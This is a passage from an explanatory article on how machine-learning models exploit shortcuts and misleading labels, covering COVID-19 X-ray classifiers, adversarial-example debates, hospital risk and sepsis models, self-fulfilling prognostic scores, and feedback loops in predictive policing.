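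The network did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the original ones. This was more surprising, because the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and were published by one research team. But the negatives were all from one hospital, the positives were from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

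A drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a network used a shortcut. Figures in scientific papers may show unusually clear cases, which would make the Spanish test harder. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and accuracy still dropped. Simpler models did no better.

The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. Next, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders.

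Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These edits are more direct evidence than the maps because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result, but a few edited images cannot show how much of the network's overall accuracy depended on these cues.

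### What a new hospital can expose

Testing on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals could not reveal these faults, because the markers predicted the diagnosis there just as they had in training. A developer who chose the network with the highest score would have been favouring networks that relied on the markers. At a new hospital, sick and healthy patients may all have the same kind of marker, and the network then loses the accuracy it gained from it.

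Testing a network on images from new hospitals only exposes its reliance on cues that change from one hospital to another. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the original and new hospitals, a network that relied on sex would keep some of its accuracy. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half that it lost at the new hospitals but inferred the rest, and a network's ability to detect sex does not prove that this one used it.

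Bell and Wang observe that machine-learning researchers typically call a correlation spurious if it fails on new data. By that standard, a classifier could legitimately use a patient's sex wherever the correlation held. But a doctor who orders an X-ray already knows the patient's sex and wants to learn about the lungs.

Developers who know about a shortcut can try to train a model not to use it. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier so that its output did not depend on the direction of the X-ray beam, and its accuracy at outside hospitals improved. Developers can similarly train a network to ignore which source an image came from. This fails when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, because the network then cannot distinguish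 the diagnoses without also distinguishing the sources.

Better data collection prevents some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested collections of COVID-19 X-rays for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Adding more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. That paper cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

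### Fragments that mean nothing to people

A person can find and name metal tokens and scanner types. But Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied cues that people cannot make sense of. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. For each picture, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to a trained network's confidence until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 50 scattered dots.

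One type of network classified 95.2% of the full pictures correctly and 94.8% of the fragments. Four people shown 100 of these fragments averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that people find meaningless.

The network might have been overconfident about meaningless input, so Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the fragments. These networks classified fragments of unseen test pictures with 95.0% accuracy, so the fragments carry information about the label throughout the dataset. On ImageNet, where Carter and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels, a network trained this way reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for one trained on whole pictures. The pixels that mattered often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza they traced the plate and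 the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

However, some of this information may come from the selection itself. A network that had processed the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, so their positions could partly encode its answer. A second network of the same type, trained on full pictures, classified the first one's fragments with only 25.8% accuracy. This fits that explanation, but it also fits the researchers' view that different networks rely on different cues. Choosing pixels at random avoids the problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each picture's pixels still reached about 51% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. So even scattered pixels that look meaningless predict the label, but probably less well than the 95% figure suggests.

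### Real features or artefacts

Researchers were already arguing about such cues because of *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes alter features that genuinely help to predict the label, whereas a common explanation had been that networks had fitted accidental details of their training data.

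They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is *robust* if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

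A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally. For example, a tiny change to the pixels leaves the shape of a dog's ears intact but may destroy a faint texture that also predicts "dog".

To test whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training photograph imperceptibly until a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

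In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every photograph of a dog might be labelled a frog. A network that learned what dogs look like from these labels would call ordinary dogs frogs and be wrong nearly every time. The trained network still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes.

These features are therefore not accidents of the training sample. But the test photographs came from the same collection, so the experiment cannot show whether the features belong to dogs and cats in general or result from how these pictures were gathered and processed.

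Several replies narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples must exploit flaws in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say only that useful fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information had leaked into the randomly relabelled pictures, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that fragile features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

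In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues separate the two kinds of adversarial example by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an altered image also changes the copies' answers. If it does, the change probably affects a feature of the data, and if not, it probably exploits a blind spot in one network. Very small changes often exploited blind spots, while larger ones mostly altered features that the copies shared. After random cropping, rotation and similar edits, the attacked network went back to the correct answer for about 86% of the blind-spot images, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

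The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions the inference that a predictive pattern must be real. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he argues that sorting patterns into signal and noise leaves out *artefacts*, which arise from the way an instrument or method processes its input. A viewer can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the light was and how strong it was, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The migraine perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

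Buckner accepts that some cues people cannot perceive may not be artefacts. Some birds see colours in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, and those colours can matter in courtship. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares. Buckner proposes two main tests. One is to see whether the same feature appears when researchers use very different methods. The other is to intervene and see what changes. Treating the migraine would not change the forest. But if altering a pattern that a network had found in a protein changed how the protein folded, the pattern would probably be more than an artefact.

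Intervention is the more useful of these two tests for the X-rays. Many different networks trained on the same images could learn to use the metal token, so their agreement would show only that the token predicts pneumonia in that dataset. Crawford's comparison between copies has the same limit. But moving the token changes the network's answer without changing the patient's lungs. Since the token is in the picture and does predict the label, asking whether it is a real feature is less useful to a hospital than asking whether it will still predict the disease among the hospital's own patients.

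### Does higher accuracy carry over?

A hospital choosing between several models might reasonably pick the one that was most accurate where it was developed. Models usually do worse on data from a new source, but their ranking may stay the same, as it did when Recht's team rebuilt the ImageNet test set. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found across many models and datasets that models with higher accuracy at the source generally had higher accuracy elsewhere. Many researchers took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should lose it in a new place. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that this pattern does not hold on some real datasets when the models are more varied.

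Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether averages hide groups of images on which models that are more accurate on their source data are not more accurate on new data. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the source collections and its accuracy on the new one was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the new images on which that correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the source collections tended to have lower accuracy on these images.

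A search for the lowest correlation will tend to find a low one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The result also held, though less strongly, when the two sets contained different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subset was not just a collection of difficult cases. But the researchers used the same images for the search and the check, so the evidence that the pattern would recur is weaker for new patients than for new models.

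The size of the subset can also give an exaggerated impression. Accuracy on all the images is a weighted average of accuracy on the 77% and on the other 23%. For the overall trend to be positive, accuracy on the 23% must rise more than three times as fast (77/23 ≈ 3.3) as it falls on the 77%. Models that do better at the source therefore lose relatively little on the 77% and gain a lot on the rest. Jarvis (2026), in the MIT News article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That can happen, but a correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across many models and does not mean that the top model comes last.

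Among the other datasets, the rule failed for about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and only 6% of a set of drawings. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore write in the published abstract only that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging.

A hospital would find it hard to tell which patients belong to the affected group. A certain kind of abnormality around the lungs appeared in 68% of the images in the X-ray subset and 61% of those in the full set, too small a difference for a doctor to use to recognise the affected patients. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with such conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest area. A hospital could check for this by comparing candidate models on its own X-rays separately for each diagnosis, as well as on average.

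Newer models that learn from both images and text gave a different result. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without further training, accuracy on the source X-rays and on the selected subset rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. The models may still rely on shortcuts. The correlation could arise because they were not trained specifically on the source hospitals and so had no advantage on either set of images, or because both sets were in their training data, since many of these collections are public.

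## Hospital records shaped by treatment and by doctors' suspicion

The metal tokens in the X-rays showed where a picture came from but had no effect on the patient. Other misleading patterns in hospital data come from the care patients receive. Medical records show how patients fared after doctors treated them, and doctors do more for the patients who worry them most.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

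In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

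The rule was therefore correct for the patients in the data. It would also hold for new patients, and pass a held-out test, as long as hospitals kept sending people with asthma to intensive care. But the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. If doctors sent a patient with asthma home because of a low predicted risk, the patient would lose the care that had made the risk low. As with body weight and heart disease in Hardt and Recht's example, a good prediction did not show what would happen if someone acted on it.

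The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic of a patient a fixed weight. (AUC, or area under the curve, is the ranking score that Zech's team used for X-rays, on which guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have rated them as safe to send home. Logistic regression made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it.

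Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used a more flexible model that people can still read:

$$\text{log odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $x_j$ is a characteristic such as age or temperature, and $f_j$ is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how much that characteristic adds to the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of characteristics that matter in combination. A doctor can look at a plot of every term. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two less readable methods (0.846 and 0.849), so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

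The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for a blood test called BUN, probably because doctors tend not to order it for patients they think are healthy.

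Someone who finds such a term can set it to zero or redraw it by hand. The data are little help in deciding how high the asthma risk should be, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care. A readable model makes a strange pattern visible, but recognising it as dangerous takes medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew it was wrong as a guide to who needed care, but the chest pain term still needed investigation.

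In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the original version of the model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the care patients actually get should count asthma as lowering the risk.

### A sepsis warning that came after the doctors' own

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, so hospitals want to know who is about to develop sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released a model that repeatedly calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's electronic record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

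Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 7% of the sepsis cases were both flagged by the model and not promptly treated with antibiotics by doctors. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found a similar AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

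Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he considered its definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

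The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and counted only predictions made before a patient met them. Even this can overstate a model's accuracy, because doctors often act on a suspicion well before the patient meets the criteria. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. To see how much this mattered, the researchers moved the cutoff for predictions earlier.

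| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of its alerts were correct, the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. When the researchers considered each type of order separately, the AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, if they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they may do when they strongly suspect sepsis. Using the order for fluids as the cutoff left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.61.

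The model might simply have had too little data so early in a stay. When doctors first acted, the typical record of a sepsis patient held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. With the earlier cutoff, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the decline in Epic's model may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier with less data, and the rest from a reliance on doctors' decisions. Either way, the model did not help to find patients before doctors suspected sepsis.

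Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The first version did worse at every site, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

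The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

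The study's definition of a case also still depended on doctors' suspicion. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so nobody with untreated sepsis could appear among the cases. The new model was also sending alerts during the study. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions. But the first version had already been sending alerts before the switch, so this comparison does not measure how many cases the alerts add in total.

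Even a perfect prediction of when a patient will meet the consensus criteria for sepsis might come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met those criteria.

### Labels that a formula computes from the inputs

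The consensus definition, Sepsis-3, creates a further difficulty because much of it is a formula. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. The liver's part of the score depends only on the blood's bilirubin level. A level up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 0, up to 1.9 scores 1, up to 5.9 scores 2, up to 11.9 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4.

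A model that receives the bilirubin level as an input can predict the liver score by learning these four thresholds, which doctors already know. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, call such predictions circular. They cite a review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis, all but one of which took their labels from the rules of a consensus definition. The datasets generally used in this research also contain the measurements those rules use.

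Their test for circularity uses readable additive models like those of Caruana's team. It measures how well a model reproduces the labels with a quantity called $D^2$. In the simplest case, where $y_n$ is a label, $\hat y_n$ the model's prediction and $\bar y$ the average label,

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}.$$

A $D^2$ of 1 means that the model reproduces every label exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. The researcher fits a model to each combination of inputs and looks for the simplest combination with a $D^2$ close to 1. The researcher then fits a model with all the inputs and checks whether the curves for the inputs outside that combination are flat at zero. Those inputs would still contribute to the predictions if the chosen ones were merely strong predictors, but they add nothing if the label is an exact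 formula of the chosen ones.

Hagmann and Riezler tried this on data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. Bilirubin alone reached a $D^2$ of 100% for the liver score. Four other measurements, including two liver enzymes, together reached 26%, and their curves went flat once bilirubin was in the model.

The test also works on a model whose inner workings are hidden, with the model's predictions used as the labels. A neural network trained on 45 measurements from the same patients gave the correct liver score 98.1% of the time. Bilirubin alone accounted for 99% of the variation in its answers, so the network had learned little more than the thresholds.

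An experiment with patents shows what happens when the defining measurements are missing. The task was to find earlier patents relevant to a new one. A patent was labeled relevant if the applicant or an examiner had cited it, or if it covered the same invention in another country. A network that received this information as input got a perfect score on the test data. When Hagmann and Riezler set those inputs to zero, as if nobody had recorded any citations yet, its score fell to zero. A network trained without those inputs scored 75.9% by comparing the patents' texts. The first network had learned nothing useful from the texts because the other inputs were enough to predict the labels.

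The liver experiment is an extreme case because the network predicted the score for the same moment as the measurement. Forecasting tomorrow's score from today's bilirubin is a real prediction problem, even though a formula still produces the label. Kidney scores, which depend on creatinine and urine output, were also less clear-cut. The best model with those two inputs reached a $D^2$ of 95%, partly because the data had few patients with high creatinine and normal urine output. Researchers must judge whether 95% is close enough to 100%.

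One way to avoid the formula is to ask doctors. In an earlier project with the Mannheim data, physicians recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. Their answers agreed only weakly with the Sepsis-3 labels (0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model trained on the doctors' answers linked sepsis to high platelet counts, which contradicts the SOFA formula but fits other research. However, these labels share a weakness with Epic's first model, because a model trained on doctors' judgements also learns to miss the cases that doctors overlook.

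### When harm makes a prediction look better

Once a hospital acts on a model, the model's accuracy can improve because patients are worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

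Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60 and 20 would survive that long.

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

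The second AUC compares each of the 80 survivors with each of the 120 patients who died, which gives 9,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, which happens in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs. In another 60 × 40 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 pairs, both patients had the same type of tumour, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71. Twenty more people have died within six months, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

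A check of *calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect, so a model that stays calibrated has made no difference to patients.

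Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model. If this model were retrained on the new records, it would predict 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, and its predictions would match the outcomes again. But the new records would include no patients with fast tumours who received radiotherapy, so they would not show that 40% of patients with fast tumours could have survived with it.

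A model's accuracy can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 patients it rates high-risk and 20 of 100 it rates low-risk would have heart attacks without treatment. The model's AUC would be 0.62. If doctors treat the high-risk group and reduce its heart attacks to 20, the AUC drops to 0.5. The model now appears worthless, although it has helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

Interpreting the change in AUC requires knowing what doctors did before. If nobody had received a treatment that helps everyone, giving it to the patients with the best outlook would raise the AUC and save lives. Withdrawing the treatment from patients with the worst outlook would also raise the AUC, but more of them would die. The asthma model would have failed more visibly than the radiotherapy model. If hospitals had sent patients with asthma home, more of the people it rated as low-risk would have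 died, and its accuracy would have fallen.

These results come from a simplified setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harmful policies with a stable or rising AUC appeared even with ordinary treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not document a hospital where this has happened, but they note that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. That kind of policy could cause this type of harm.

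They recommend testing such a model with a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to see its predictions or not, then compares how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime.

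## Crime forecasts trained on where police were sent

In the hospital cases, acting on a prediction changed what happened to the patient. A feedback loop can also form when a model's output affects only which events people observe, not the events themselves. This can happen in *predictive policing*, which uses software to forecast where crimes will occur or who will commit them. If police patrol where the software forecasts crime and then train it on the crimes they find there, its forecasts affect its later training data.

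A police record exists only if someone committed a crime and the police recorded it. For a district $i$,

$$\text{records}_i = c_i \times q_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the number of crimes and $q_i$ is the share of them that enters the police database. A district with 100 crimes, 40% of them recorded, has as many records as a district with 200 crimes and 20% recorded, and the records alone cannot tell the two apart.

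For crimes that patrols discover, $q_i$ depends on where the patrols go. Other crimes are recorded only if somebody reports them and the police accept the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

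### Drug crime in Oakland

Estimating $q_i$ requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

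Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest American vendors of crime forecasts. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, and estimates the crime rate in square $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the square's background rate. Each earlier recorded crime, at time $t_i$, raises the estimate by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and $\omega$, and this increase fades at a speed set by $\omega$. Police would give extra attention each day to the squares with the highest estimates.

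In Lum and Isaac's simulation of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The formula produced this disparity without using any data on race. PredPol argued that omitting race ruled out civil rights violations, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology.

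The algorithm could inherit this disparity from past policing, even without a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in every square the algorithm targeted, and they fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The forecasts for targeted squares then rose further above the rest than they had without the extra crimes. The size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%, but the result does not depend on the health survey, as Lum points out in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*.

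Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. The researchers had chosen drugs because health surveys offered an independent comparison, while most other crimes have no representative local count.

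### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B, with equal crime. The urn contains balls marked A or B, representing past records. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, which is equally likely in either district, the officer adds another ball with the same letter.

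Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district. It doesn't change on days when the officer finds nothing, so the table shows only the recorded crimes in one possible run.

| Recorded crime | Found in | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Second | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Third | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
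| Fourth | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Fifth | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Nothing in the process pulls A's share back towards 50%. When A has two balls and B has one, the next recorded crime will raise A's share to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lower it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it started. The loop therefore has a gain of one: on average, an accidental imbalance neither shrinks nor grows as a share of the records. The lead in absolute numbers does grow. By the time the urn holds 300 balls, A will on average have 200 and B 100, which looks like much stronger evidence than two against one.

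If the officer chose districts by coin toss, the first five recorded crimes would all come from the same district about 6% of the time. With the urn, this happens 33% of the time. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Starting with more records reduces the role of luck but preserves any imbalance already in them. In the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues compared an area with 609 past drug incidents to one with 7. Even if the two areas had equal crime from then on, an urn that started with those numbers would keep sending about 99% of patrols to the first.

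A held-out test would not expose the mistake, because when 90% of patrols go to A, about 90% of newly discovered crimes come from A, as in the old records.

If the crime rates differ, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, B ends up with all the patrols. That is the right choice for finding as many crimes as possible, but it is a badly wrong estimate of where crime occurs, because B has only 52% of it.

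This outcome can take a very long time. In the 10% and 11% example, the number of balls for B grows roughly as the number for A raised to the power of 1.1. If each starts with one ball and early luck favors neither, B would reach 90% of patrols only after tens of billions of recorded crimes. Until then, luck and old records can matter more than the real difference between A and B.

The process is faster when the crime rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the two Oakland areas that had the most drug records, giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to one area moved towards 100%, although that area had only 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug use.

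### Correcting for unequal patrols

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, but 90 of 100 discovered crimes come from A because 90% of patrols go there. They would keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%. On average, that leaves 9 records from each district.

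In general, if $p$ is the chance of a patrol in A and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances of finding a crime during a visit, the expected numbers of new records that survive the correction have the ratio

$$\frac{p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)}{(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p} = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}.$$

The patrol probabilities cancel, and the urn settles at the true ratio. Survey statisticians use a related method in which they keep every record but weight each by one divided by its chance of inclusion.

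A police force could apply the correction without knowing how the forecasting software works, because the correction changes only the software's input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not approach the true ratio. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

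The method discards 82 of 100 records in the 90:10 example. It also fails if a district has no chance of a patrol, because there are then no discoveries from it to keep or reweight. This can happen when police always patrol only the top-ranked places, and sending some patrols to randomly chosen places would prevent it.

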